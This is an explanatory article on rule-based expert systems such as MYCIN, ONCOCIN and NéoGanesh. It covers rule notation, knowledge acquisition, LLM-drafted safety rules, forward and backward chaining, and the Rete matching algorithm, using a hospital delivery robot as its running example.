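# Rule-based expert systems: how their rules work, and why safe built-in behaviour is hard to specify

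## What a rule-based expert system is

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and applies those rules to the facts of a case. It then either gives advice to a person or carries out an action itself. Such programs have recommended antibiotics and adjusted breathing machines. In the 1980s they were among the first products of artificial intelligence (AI) research to be widely used in business.

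The best-documented example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected nearly a decade of the group's experiments in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. The opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, defines an expert system as one designed to provide expert-level solutions to complex problems, in a form that people can understand and easily extend. Rules make a system easier to understand and extend because a doctor who has never programmed can read a single rule, object to it and ask for a change that leaves most of the program untouched.

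### The parts, seen in one consultation

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide a rule-based expert system into a set of rules, a data base and an interpreter. The data base is more often called working memory, and the interpreter is more often called the inference engine.

A rule has a condition part and an action part. Here is MYCIN's rule 036 in plain English: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. Working memory holds the current facts, such as the fact that a culture came from the patient's blood. The inference engine repeatedly picks a rule that applies to these facts and carries out its action, which usually adds a fact. Because the engine is separate from the rules and contains no medical knowledge,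 it can work with rules on another subject. The Stanford group later turned MYCIN's engine into a general tool called EMYCIN.

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces parts of a consultation about a 55-year-old man. The program prints numbered questions and the doctor types the answers. The first questions cover the patient's name, sex and age, then any cultures that have grown. When the doctor enters the source of the specimen as "BLOD", the program corrects it to blood. The doctor does not yet know which organism it is, which is normal because a full laboratory identification takes one to two days or more. A very ill patient cannot wait that long for treatment, but the laboratory can already report that the organism is a gram-negative rod. The program stores each answer in working memory as an object, an attribute and a value (organism 1, gram stain, negative).

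MYCIN works backwards from what it has to establish, so it asks the doctor a question only when its rules cannot supply the fact. In one consultation, it asks about fifty questions, then prints a diagnosis of bacteria in the bloodstream with four candidate organisms, including *E. coli*. It recommends a single drug that covers all four, gentamicin, at 119 mg every eight hours for ten days. It calculates the dose from the patient's weight at 1.7 mg per kilogram and adds a note to modify it if the kidneys fail. At its largest, the program had about 500 rules.

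The remaining part is the explanation facility, which lets the doctor type WHY instead of answering any question. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) gives an example from another consultation, in which question 15 asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program displays rule 037 and lists the conditions that already hold (a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen) and the one still open, that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that condition also holds, there is strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displays the rule that uses the family. The doctor can also type HOW to see where a fact came from. For the gram stain, the program replies that the doctor supplied it at question 11.

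The program needs only a simple mechanism to explain itself. It records which rules it tried and translates them into English on demand. Because the mechanism is so simple, the explanation shows the rule the program used but gives no reason to believe it, so a doctor who doubts rule 037 has to dispute it with the people who wrote it.

### A short history

Lists of if-then rules are far older than computers. By about 650 BC, Babylonian scribes had catalogued thousands of them, including some that predicted a patient's fate from symptoms. In 1943, the logician Emil Post proposed rules of this form as a general mechanism of computation. Allen Newell brought them into AI to model human thinking. In the 1960s, conversations with him led Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford to try them in DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. According to *The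 Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, DENDRAL was the first AI program to stress specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods.

MYCIN came out of that work. The group first planned a monitor that would check prescriptions and warn of unsuitable antibiotics. There was good reason to want one, since expert reviewers in a 1972 study of a 500-bed hospital judged only 13% of antibiotic treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational. But a monitor would have needed data from three separate hospital computers, as well as expert knowledge of antibiotics to judge the prescriptions. The group avoided the first problem by building a consultant that asked the doctor for the data instead. MYCIN later did well in a blinded trial against human prescribers. Clancey, who joined the project as a student, recalls that in 1975 the group did not yet call it an expert system.

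Companies took up the idea in the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, whose rule base kept growing, to configure customers' computer orders. Software firms sold "shells", which were inference engines to which buyers added their own rules. The name "expert system" became less common in the 1990s. One explanation is that the systems fell short of what their promoters had promised. Another is that rule engines became so ordinary that nobody needed a special word for them. The two explanations are compatible. Getting rules from busy specialists proved slow and expensive, while suppliers such as SAP and Oracle built rule engines into their business software. Researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from data.

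The technique is still in daily use. Insurers and banks keep their pricing and lending conditions in business rule engines. An access policy on a company network has the same form: if the user belongs to the payroll group and the device is registered, open the file. Hospitals use alerts, and a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy is a simple if-then rule. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), guidance from the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, counts computerised alerts and reminders as clinical decision support. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did. The guidance is evidence that this task has survived, but it doesn't show how much of the software consists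 of rules, because the FDA sorts software by what it does and what data it takes in.

### Advice and action

MYCIN only recommended drugs, and a doctor who thought the dose absurd could ignore it. When an expert system controls a machine, nobody reviews its output before it takes effect. This difference matters more for safety than almost any detail of how the rules work, because a person can catch a bad recommendation before it does harm, whereas a controller has already acted on its error by the time somebody notices.

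Two programs for intensive-care patients who depended on a ventilator, a machine that helps them breathe, show the difference. The Ventilator Manager, which Fagan, Kunz and colleagues describe in *Extensions to the Rule-Based Formalism for a Monitoring Task*, took readings automatically every two or ten minutes but could only print its conclusions. If the patient had been breathing too heavily for more than eight minutes, for example, it could suggest reducing the volume of each breath by 15%. Clinicians often had reasons to do otherwise. They had information the program lacked, disagreed with its advice, or put off a change to avoid disturbing the patient in the next bed. The program therefore could not assume that anyone had followed its advice, and it needed extra rules to work out from the readings what the staff had done.

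NéoGanesh, a French system of the 1990s, adjusted the ventilator without a clinician's intervention. Every two or five minutes it classified the patient's breathing and, if necessary, changed the level of assistance. If the patient stopped inhaling, it immediately switched the ventilator to a mode in which the machine does all the breathing. Dojat, Pachet and colleagues (1997), in *NéoGanesh*, explain that most such systems only give advice because medical reasoning is complex, the signals are noisy, someone is liable for mistakes, and there are social and cultural obstacles. They chose to keep the task narrow. NéoGanesh handled one mode of ventilation, for patients who could still breathe to some extent on their own, and did not account for heart failure or problems with oxygen supply. Twenty-one rules covered diagnosis and therapy, and another twenty dealt with how the patient's state changed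 over time.

Five patients were each ventilated for 24 hours with NéoGanesh and 24 hours without it. Their breathing stayed in the comfortable range 91% of the time with the system and 71% without it, and time in severe situations fell from 18% to 4%. This shows that a rule-based controller can work at the bedside, but it shows little about how often it would fail, because there were only five patients and the figures varied widely between them. The designers let NéoGanesh make small, frequent pressure adjustments by itself, but it could only recommend taking the patient off the ventilator altogether, and the clinician made that larger decision.

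It is easy to overrate the protection a human reader gives. American law exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional using it can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the FDA's position that software for time-critical decisions may not allow such a review. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also weigh how automated the software is. In one of the FDA's own examples, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from familiar measurements, but the same program stays under its oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. People also tend to go along with a computer's suggestion because a computer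 made it, and if they always accept, the program is in practice acting on its own. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that the FDA considers this tendency, called automation bias, a particular risk when time is short.

### Innate behaviour and unfriendly environments

A robot's *initial rules* are the rules it has when someone first switches it on, before any experience. Its *innate behaviour* is whatever it does because of those rules. For example, a robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards shows innate behaviour if it stops on its first morning when a sensor reports something close ahead. If after a month of trips it starts using the east lift more often because the west one is slow before noon, that behaviour is learned.

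Everything in MYCIN was innate in this sense. Scott and colleagues distinguish its static knowledge, which it has at the start of every consultation, from the dynamic knowledge it gathers about one patient. The program did not learn from one consultation to the next. Only its authors could change the rules, and the next consultation then started with the revised set.

An *unfriendly environment* is one that is unpredictable or dangerous, or that contains people who are trying to make the system fail. MYCIN's environment was very friendly, because it dealt with a single doctor who wanted the right answer and could type "unknown" when in doubt. The robot's corridor is much less friendly. Porters leave beds in it, the floor may be wet, and a bored visitor may stand in front of the robot to see what happens. The designers of NéoGanesh dealt with part of this problem by limiting which patients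 and which mode of ventilation the rules had to cover. Designers of a robot for a public corridor can rarely limit its environment in this way.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* is checking that the rules are consistent with one another and meet their written specification. *Validation* is checking that the specified behaviour is right for the real world. Suppose a family orders a front door 80 cm wide. The joiner verifies the finished door by measuring it and confirming that it is 80 cm wide. But the door fails validation if the grandmother uses a wheelchair 82 cm wide, because the family specified a width that is too narrow for her.

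Rules can go wrong in the same two ways. Suppose a rule recommends gentamicin whenever the organism is probably *Pseudomonas*. Verifying it would mean checking whether it matches what the specialists wrote down and whether another rule forbids the drug for the same patient. The rule could pass both checks and still be bad medical advice, because laboratories in MYCIN's time were finding more and more *Pseudomonas* that resisted gentamicin. Only evidence about patients and bacteria can show whether the advice is good. Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought the label should have named the three doctors whose knowledge the rules represented. Checking the printout against the doctors' knowledge is verification, and it would not show whether the doctors were mistaken.

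Both checks are mostly done before a system goes into use. In *Monitoring in the Healthcare Setting*, Chesani, Enright and colleagues (2015) distinguish them from monitoring, which observes the real system while it runs. A hospital would want monitoring as well because, as resistance to gentamicin shows, a rule that was valid when the specialists approved it can become invalid a few years later even if nobody has changed it.

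## Writing knowledge as rules

An inference engine can apply a rule only if the rule and the facts share a form. In MYCIN that form is a triple of object, attribute and value, and the program stores the doctor's answers as such triples. Shortliffe (1976) notes in *Details of the Consultation System* that AI programs commonly used them. The triple (Bob, age, 22), for example, records that Bob is 22. MYCIN's objects are the things in a case, such as the patient, the cultures, the organisms that grew in them and the drugs. In 1975 the program had 65 attributes to describe them. An organism's identity has only one true value, a patient's drug allergies can have several, and fever is either yes or no. MYCIN also stores a certainty factor with each value, a number from -1 to +1 for how far the evidence supports it.

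A condition looks like a triple with the object left open. MYCIN's test for a negative gram stain, written in the programming language LISP, is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. SAME is the comparison, GRAM is the attribute, GRAMNEG is the value, and CNTXT is a variable that stands for the object being tested. When the engine applies the rule to organism 1, it replaces CNTXT with organism 1, looks up that organism's gram stain and compares it with GRAMNEG. The same rule therefore works for every organism in every patient. Because CNTXT stands for the same organism in all of a rule's conditions, a rule about gram-negative rods matches neither organism if only organism 1 is gram-negative and only organism 2 is rod-shaped.

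Sometimes the fact a rule needs belongs to a related object. MYCIN's rule 124 is about a streptococcus from a throat culture, but the program records the body site with the culture rather than the organism. It keeps a tree that links each organism to the culture it came from, and it follows the link to find the site.

### Two rules taken apart

Here is RULE037 as Shortliffe gives it, slightly reworded.

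If
1. the organism's identity is not yet certain,
2. its gram stain is negative,
3. its shape is rod, and
4. it is aerobic (it grows in oxygen),

then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that its class is *Enterobacteriaceae*, the family that includes *E. coli*.

In the consultation where the doctor typed WHY, the rule with this number had somewhat different conditions, including one about infections caught in hospital. In both versions, all the conditions must hold. The engine tests them in order and drops the rule as soon as one fails. To express "or" between whole conditions, an author usually writes several rules with the same conclusion. The number 0.8 is a certainty factor supplied by the medical expert.

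Conditions 2 to 4 draw on bacteriology, while condition 1 keeps the program from inferring the family of an organism that the laboratory has already identified. The rule thus mixes medical knowledge with an instruction about when the rule is worth using, and the notation doesn't distinguish the two.

The Stanford group separated some of this in ONCOCIN, a later program that advised doctors on chemotherapy for cancer patients in clinical trials. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) labels the parts of ONCOCIN's Rule 75 roughly as follows.

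| Part | Rule 75 |
|---|---|
| Value to be set | the current reduced dose |
| Context | any drug in the combinations MOPP or PAVe |
| Conditions | this is the first cycle of treatment since a cycle was broken off, and the blood counts give no reason to reduce the dose |
| Action | set the dose to 75% of the previous dose |

MOPP and PAVe are drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease. The first condition is a reason to lower the dose, and the second is a reason not to lower it further. A MYCIN rule would have listed the drug names among its conditions. ONCOCIN puts them on a separate line, the context, which the engine checks first, so it never tests the conditions of Rule 75 for a patient on other drugs. A doctor reading the rule can also see at once which patients it concerns. The context can be wrong, though, and Suwa and colleagues found that this usually caused the conflicts between two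 ONCOCIN rules.

ONCOCIN also marks each rule as a definition, a normal rule or a default. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, 1981) gives Rule 78, a default for all drugs, alongside Rule 75. The program tries Rule 78 only after every other way of finding the dose has failed. If the blood counts require a reduction, the program calculates one figure from the white cells and another from the platelets, then reduces the dose by the smaller of the two.

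### Five rules for a delivery robot

The hospital delivery robot can start with five rules.

- D1: If an obstacle is nearer than 1 m, record a hazard.
- D2: If a hazard is recorded, stop.
- D3: If a delivery is pending and no hazard is recorded, drive.
- D4: If the battery is below 10%, go to the charger.
- D5: If stopped for over 60 seconds with a delivery pending, reverse and try another route.

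The facts fit the same kind of triple: (robot, obstacle distance, 0.8 m), (robot, delivery, pending) and (robot, battery, 64%). The rules need no variable when there is only one robot, but with ten, each rule has to begin "for any robot R" and use the same R throughout. Otherwise, an obstacle in front of robot 3 will stop robot 7.

D1 adds a fact to working memory but does not control the motors. D2 and D3 test for that fact. Recording the hazard separately takes one more rule than writing "if an obstacle is nearer than 1 m, stop", but it makes the system easier to extend. If the hospital later fits a sensor for wet floors, an engineer can add one rule that records a hazard when the floor is wet, and D2 and D3 will respond to it without any change.

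The drawback is that no single rule now connects an obstacle with stopping. Tonguthaisri (2003), in *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning*, counts this among the standard weaknesses of rule-based systems: each rule is easy to read, but the chain from one to the next is hard to trace when the rules can be anywhere in a long list. Five rules are few enough to read together, but for a larger set the program has to keep an index. For each attribute, MYCIN stored a list of the rules that test it and another of the rules that set it.

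### Production rules, logic rules and decision tables

MYCIN's rules, ONCOCIN's and the robot's are all *production rules*, which carry out an action when a condition holds. The action can be anything the program is able to do, such as adding or deleting a fact, turning a wheel, or changing what the program is working on. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give an example of the last from R1, the program that became XCON. If R1 is placing modules of a certain kind in a cabinet and has determined which module to try, one of its rules switches it to checking the panel space for another component. This freedom makes production rules the natural choice for a robot. But it also makes a rule's effect depend on when it runs and what other rules have done before it, so nobody can tell from D3 alone whether the robot will move.

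A *logic-programming rule* states that one thing is true whenever certain others are. Programmers usually write the conclusion first, so D1 becomes

hazard(R) ← distance(R, D) and D < 1

which means that robot R has a hazard if its nearest obstacle is at distance D and D is less than 1. In this version nothing "records" the hazard. It simply follows from the distance, and it no longer follows once the obstacle has gone. In the pure form of the notation the order of the rules makes no difference either (in Prolog, the best-known logic-programming language, it sometimes does). A program that checks proofs can therefore work out whether a set of such rules contradicts itself, without simulating the robot. Actions fit less well. "Stop" is not a statement that can be true or false, so the author has to rewrite D2 as "the robot should stop" and leave another program to work the brakes.

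A *decision table* lists every combination of conditions and the outcome for each. Here are D2, D3 and D4 in that form. D1 and D5 are missing because D1 only supplies the first column and D5 depends on how long the robot has been standing.

| Hazard recorded | Delivery pending | Battery below 10% | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | stop (D2), go to charger (D4) |
| yes | yes | no | stop (D2) |
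| yes | no | yes | stop (D2), go to charger (D4) |
| yes | no | no | stop (D2) |
| no | yes | yes | drive (D3), go to charger (D4) |
| no | yes | no | drive (D3) |
| no | no | yes | go to charger (D4) |
| no | no | no | none |

Three rows contain two actions and one row contains none, problems that are much harder to notice in the list of rules. What the robot does in those rows depends on the inference engine. The table's size is a weakness, because each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so ten conditions need 1,024.

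A designer can use more than one notation. ONCOCIN ran on production rules, and a companion program generated tables from them. Suwa and colleagues report that both the cancer specialists and the programmers found these tables much easier to interpret than the individual rules. The same arrangement would probably suit the robot, since the nurses and porters who ought to review its behaviour are unlikely to read rule listings.

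### What the notation loses

Tonguthaisri gives an example of how exact matching can fail. A rule shuts a motor down if "the motor is hot", but working memory contains "the motor is running hot". Although a person would take both to mean the same thing, the expressions don't match, so the engine leaves the motor on without any error message.

The usual defence is a fixed vocabulary. MYCIN stores the permitted values of most attributes, so a doctor's answer has to be one of the terms the rules use. This works when one person types the answers to the program's questions, but it is harder to enforce when the facts come from equipment made by different companies. If the hospital replaces the robot's camera and the new one reports "bed" or "person" where the old one reported "obstacle", D1 will never match again, and the robot will drive towards patients even though none of its five rules has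 changed.

Vague words cause a different difficulty. A nurse asked when the robot should stop will say "when it gets too close to somebody", but D1 needs a number. If that number is 1 m, an obstacle at 0.99 m is a hazard and one at 1.01 m is not, although the sensor may well be wrong by more than that. Medical rules have the same sharp cutoffs. One of ONCOCIN's rules sets the dose figure for the drug DTIC at 25% when the white-cell count is at least 1.5 thousand and below 2 thousand, so it covers a patient at 1.99 but not one at 2.00. MYCIN even treats something as known only if its certainty factor exceeds 0.2, a figure that, according to Shortliffe, the group chose by experience.

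*Fuzzy rules* avoid a sharp cutoff by letting a condition be partly true. An obstacle at 1.2 m could be "somewhat near", and the robot could slow down somewhat. The robot behaves more smoothly, but somebody still has to choose how quickly "near" becomes less true with distance, and that choice is no easier to justify than the 1 m cutoff.

The most serious loss is the reasoning behind each rule. In 1975 Clancey wrote an essay about one short MYCIN rule, which forbids tetracycline for patients under seven. He understood every word of it but could not see why it was correct. Tetracycline can permanently discolour teeth that are still forming, but the rule does not mention this. A doctor who knows the reason can weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat, which a program with only the rule cannot do. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*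 (1981), Clancey argued more generally that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about what justifies it.

Some knowledge is implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. Clancey gives the example of a rule with one condition about the patient's age and another about alcoholism. If the age condition comes first, the engine rejects the rule for a child without checking the second condition. Swapping the conditions wouldn't change the rule's logic, but the program would then ask users whether five-year-old patients were alcoholics.

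D1 has a reason behind it too. Suppose the designer chose 1 m because the loaded robot needs 0.6 m to stop at walking pace. Two years later, an engineer raises the speed limit, and the stopping distance grows to 1.3 m. Nothing in D1 shows that its number depended on the speed, so nobody changes it, and the robot now hits things it has correctly detected. The easiest remedy is to write the reason next to the rule, where the next engineer can read it, even though the engine doesn't use it. Bobrow and colleagues report that one of the most useful products of the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system for oil exploration, was a document that listed its rules and their justifications.

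### Getting rules from people

Asking experts to state their rules works badly. An open request such as "tell me all you know about staph infections" draws out only a fraction of what the expert knows, according to Cardiff University's account of MYCIN's successors. Bobrow and colleagues, drawing on three industrial projects, recommend watching experts solve real cases instead of having them describe how they do it. The person who does this, the *knowledge engineer*, collects five to ten test cases and starts with a single expert. From those sessions the engineer drafts instructions in half-formal language, then works through the cases by following the draft to the letter while the expert watches. The expert quickly notices missing or wrong steps. At first every case reveals an important omission, and the simple rules start to gain exceptions.

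Such a session produces rules like D5. A porter asked how to push a trolley would probably not think to mention it, but an engineer playing the robot with only D1 to D4 would get stuck behind a parked bed and see that another rule was needed.

Writing the rules for an expert system takes more than one expert. The Dipmeter Advisor's builders learned late in the project that the specialist who had supplied the first rules worked in a very different style from others in the field. At Xerox, the team behind Pride, a system that helps engineers design the paper path inside copiers, wrote out the knowledge before writing any code. The document ran to more than twenty closely typed pages, with over a hundred pages of appendices, and the experts passed it round and corrected it.

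Randall Davis, a member of the MYCIN group, tried to do without the knowledge engineer. His program TEIRESIAS, which Davis (1979) describes in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, lets a doctor correct MYCIN directly when it gets a case wrong. In his example, MYCIN lists two likely organisms, and the doctor objects to one of them, *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS displays rule 184, which produced that answer. The doctor agrees with the rule but not with its first condition, that the organism's category is unknown, because he thinks MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. TEIRESIAS then lists the two rules that might have supplied it and marks the condition on which each one failed. The doctor agrees that both rules are correct and that neither applies to this case, so a rule must be missing. TEIRESIAS prompts him for one that would identify this organism as a member of the *Enterobacteriaceae*,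 which is far easier for him to supply than a general account of what he knows about blood infections.

The doctor types two conditions in English, that the infection is primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and that the site is one of the normally sterile ones. TEIRESIAS, which works largely word by word, turns these into four conditions. From the word "infection" alone, it produces the condition that the patient caught the infection in hospital. It prints its version for approval, the doctor corrects it in a few exchanges, and the result becomes rule 383.

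The demonstration is genuine, but the test was easy because Davis created the fault himself by deleting an existing rule. The method also assumes that the inference engine is sound and that a doctor can learn to think in rules. It finds a gap only after a case has exposed it, which is acceptable when an expert is testing a program that gives advice. A robot's builders would discover its missing rules this way only after collisions, unless someone staged the cases beforehand.

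Writing the rules still took a lot of labour, a difficulty researchers call the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. Davis puts the effort of assembling a knowledge base by hand at up to several person-years, and larger systems took much more. Tonguthaisri gives about 20 person-years for MYCIN, though the group was also inventing much of the machinery. R1 grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500 as it became XCON, which took more than 50 person-years. Bobrow and colleagues found that nearly half of the added rules refined what the program already did, while the rest covered new types of computer or new tasks such as laying out cables. They had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months, which made it worthwhile for Digital Equipment, but few organisations had a problem that valuable.

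Collecting knowledge for rules takes less work where people have already written it down. This is partly why ONCOCIN's builders chose cancer trials. Each trial follows a document, often 40 to 60 pages long, that specifies the drugs, the tests and the reasons for changing a dose. The builders encoded the most complex of these documents at Stanford in only a month. They still needed the cancer specialists, because turning the text into rules raised many questions and no document covers every problem that arises in treatment. Even careful text leaves decisions to the person who writes the rules. Bobrow and colleagues conclude that a knowledge engineer designs knowledge as much as extracts it. Clancey came to a similar view, writing in 1993 that the MYCIN group had thought it was copying rules out of doctors' heads when it was really building new models of medicine.

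### Rules drafted by language models

A large language model can draft fifty plausible rules in a minute, so the difficulty moves from writing rules to deciding which to keep. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) propose that a person state a goal in ordinary language, together with the laws and safety principles that apply. The language model then lists conditions under which the goal would be met, merges those that overlap, translates them into logic and identifies which are necessary and which are sufficient. A separate checker tests each rule for correct form, contradictions with existing rules and breaches of safety requirements. Only rules that pass all three tests enter the knowledge base.

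The experiment tested only the drafting, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on two driving tasks. The paper reports no run of the checker and lists automated solvers for finding conflicts between rules as future work. The principles came partly from a published formalisation of German traffic law and partly from ChatGPT, which was used to extend the list.

For the first task, merging into heavy traffic, the model proposed eight conditions and reduced them to four: the driver is in control and alert, the speed is suitable, other vehicles are far enough away, and the traffic allows a merge. For the second, holding a constant speed on a motorway, it reduced eight conditions to six. Rehan and colleagues consider this a success, and the lists are sensible.

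The judgements about the lists are less reliable. In the merging task, the model first classified only two of the four conditions as necessary. But when the procedure checked nearly the same question by removing conditions from the full set, removing any one of the four made the merge impossible. In the motorway task, the model judged that two sets of conditions each guarantee a constant speed, but one of them does not require the road to be free of obstacles.

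The translation into logic went wrong in a way that matters more for safety. The condition about sufficient distance for merging became

∀x (sd_front(x) ∧ sd_rear(x) ← ¬dense(x))

which means that for any vehicle x, if the traffic is not dense, there is a safe distance in front of it and behind it. The original sentence was a requirement that the driver has to meet. The formula is a claim about the world, and a false one, since a car can follow far too closely on a nearly empty road. A system that used the rule could conclude that it had room to merge without measuring the gap.

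A current model might make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4o mini, but the proposed checker is unlikely to catch the rest. This formula follows the grammar and need not contradict any other rule in the knowledge base, and a safety test that relied on it would classify the merge as safe. Somebody who knows how people drive would have to read the formula and object to it, so an expert would still be needed to review the rules, even if not to supply them.

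## How the system gets from input to action

An expert can read and approve five rules one at a time and still be surprised by what the robot does, because its behaviour also depends on the inference engine, which controls when each rule runs.

### The match-choose-act cycle

*Rete* (Forgy, 1982) describes the basic cycle of OPS5, the rule language used for R1. The engine finds the rules that match, chooses one, carries out its actions, and repeats until no rule matches. A robot's cycle has an extra step for reading its sensors.

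```
repeat:
    READ    copy new readings and requests into working memory
    MATCH   list every rule whose conditions hold, with the facts
            that satisfy them; leave out entries that have already fired
    if the list is empty, wait for new input and start again
    CHOOSE  pick one entry from the list
    ACT     carry out that rule's actions, in order
```

Each entry consists of a rule and particular facts. In a hospital with ten robots, D1 appears on the list once for each robot near an obstacle. Forgy calls the list the *conflict set*. In CLIPS, a rule language that NASA developed in the 1980s, it is the *agenda*. A rule *fires* when the engine carries out its actions.

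The engine fires only one rule per cycle because that rule may change the facts on which the others depend. A rule on the list in one cycle may therefore no longer be on it in the next.

The engine leaves out entries that have already fired so that it doesn't get stuck. After D1 records a hazard, the obstacle is still there in the next cycle, so D1 matches again and could keep firing forever. *Following the Rules*, a chapter of the CLIPS User's Guide, calls the remedy *refraction*, after the short rest a nerve cell needs between pulses. A rule fires once on a given set of facts, and can fire again only when one of those facts is new or has been deleted and re-entered.

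### Forwards from the facts, backwards from a question

Suppose the robot has a full battery, no delivery, and an obstacle 0.8 m away.

| Cycle | Rule that matches | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 (obstacle nearer than 1 m) | D1 fires and adds a hazard to working memory |
| 2 | D2 (hazard recorded) | D2 fires and stops the motors |
| 3 | none | the engine waits for new input |

This is *forward chaining*. Nobody asked whether there was a hazard. A reading arrived, and the engine worked out what followed from it.

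MYCIN uses *backward chaining*, which begins with a question. Shortliffe traces the start of a consultation roughly like this:

1. The top rule, RULE092, recommends treatment if some organism requires it. The program therefore has to find out whether there is such an organism.
2. According to RULE090, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. The program has no organisms on record yet, so it asks the doctor whether there are any.
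3. Five rules can help to decide whether an organism is significant. One of them, RULE038, concludes that it probably is if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
4. No rule can work out where the culture came from, so the program asks the doctor.

If the doctor answers "blood", which is normally sterile, RULE038 succeeds. Its conclusion supplies the fact that RULE090 needed, and RULE090 then does the same for RULE092.

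Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, do this work. MONITOR checks a rule's conditions one at a time. When it needs a fact that the program doesn't have, it calls FINDOUT, which looks up the rules that could supply the fact and passes each one back to MONITOR. Because each procedure can call the other, the chain of calls can be as long as the case requires.

MYCIN can get a fact by asking the doctor or by applying its rules, and the order depends on the kind of fact. It asks first for laboratory results, such as the identity of an organism, because the doctor may have the report at hand. It tries to infer them only if the answer is "unknown". MYCIN tries its rules first for facts that doctors themselves have to infer, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, and asks only if the rules fail. It stores every answer, so it doesn't ask the same question twice.

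FINDOUT also tries every rule that bears on a fact, even after one succeeds, before MONITOR tests the condition that needs it. Shortliffe notes that the order in which MYCIN lists those rules therefore has no effect on its advice. In forward chaining, the order of the rules may affect the result.

Backward chaining suits a consultation, which starts from a question and should not waste the doctor's time. But the program discovers only what some question leads it to look for. A robot has to react to a child who runs into the corridor, even if it was working out which lift to take. Its designer could make it check for hazards many times a second, but would then have to think of every such check in advance, so forward chaining is the more natural choice.

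### How Rete avoids repeating the match

Matching can take up most of a rule-based system's running time, and more than nine-tenths in some systems Forgy mentions. A simple engine compares every condition with every fact in every cycle, so 1,000 conditions and 500 facts require 500,000 comparisons per cycle. Nearly all of these give the same result as in the previous cycle, because one rule usually changes only a few facts.

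Forgy's Rete algorithm keeps the results from one cycle to the next. Before the system runs, a compiler turns the conditions of all the rules into a network of small tests. While the system runs, the engine sends only changes through the network, as packets called *tokens*. A token carries a plus sign if a fact has entered working memory and a minus sign if a fact has left it. When the distance to an obstacle changes from 0.8 m to 0.9 m, the engine sends two tokens, one to remove the old reading and one to add the new one.

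D5 shows how the network works for ten robots. The rule applies if a robot has stood still for over 60 seconds and has a delivery pending. One test in the network picks out the robots that have stood still long enough, and another picks out those with pending deliveries. Both tests lead to a node that checks whether the two facts concern the same robot. The node has two inputs and a memory for each. For example, its left memory might hold robots 2 and 7, which have both stood still for over a minute.

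A delivery for robot 7 comes in. Its token passes the delivery test and reaches the node, which stores it in the right memory and compares it with the two entries in the left one. The node matches robot 7, joins the two facts and passes them to the end of the network, where D5 for robot 7 is added to the conflict set. The engine does not recheck the eight other robots, and tests for distance or battery level reject the token at once. If a nurse cancels the delivery, a minus token follows the same path, deletes the stored copy and removes D5 for robot 7 from the conflict set.

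D3 also tests for a pending delivery, so the compiler builds that test once and both rules share it. D3's other condition, that no hazard is recorded, requires a different kind of Rete node. For each pending delivery, this node stores the number of hazards recorded for the same robot and lets the delivery through only while that number is zero.

The saving in time costs memory. If W is the number of facts and C the number of conditions in a rule, then in the worst case the number of stored tokens grows as

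W^C

In the best case it doesn't depend on W. The worst case arises when a rule's conditions hardly restrict one another. Suppose there are 100 idle robots and a rule begins "if robot A is idle, robot B is idle and robot C is idle". If the rule allows the same robot to appear more than once, the network has to keep track of 100³, or a million, combinations. Requiring all three robots to be on the same floor would remove most of them.

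Rete also relies on the facts changing slowly, which is one of Forgy's three conditions for using it. The others are that a compiler can break the rules' patterns into separate tests, and that the facts contain no variables. If most of the data changes in every cycle, the engine mostly updates stored results that it will never use again. A robot with dozens of sensors, each sending a reading ten times a second, comes close to this. Its engineers could write a small program that reports a change only when an obstacle crosses the 1 m line. The network would then have far less to do, but the 1 m limit would move from D1 into code that no nurse or porter is likely to read.

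Forgy's systems had between a few hundred and somewhat more than a thousand patterns and facts. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, tested Rete on programs that each wrote at least 100,000 rules of their own. Matching time grew in proportion to the number of rules in every program, so learning could make a program slower. Much of the wasted work came from nodes that received a token on one side while the memory on the other side was empty, so they could not produce a match. Doorenbos disconnected these nodes until they had something to compare. His version, Rete/UL, ran about a hundred times faster with 100,000 rules and removed the steady slowdown in all but one of the programs. For five rules, a plain loop is fast enough and much easier to check.

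### Choosing one rule from several

Rete finds the rules that match, and *conflict resolution* determines which one fires. CLIPS keeps its agenda sorted and always fires the rule at the top. It sorts first by *salience*, a priority from -10,000 to 10,000 that the author can give a rule. The default is zero.

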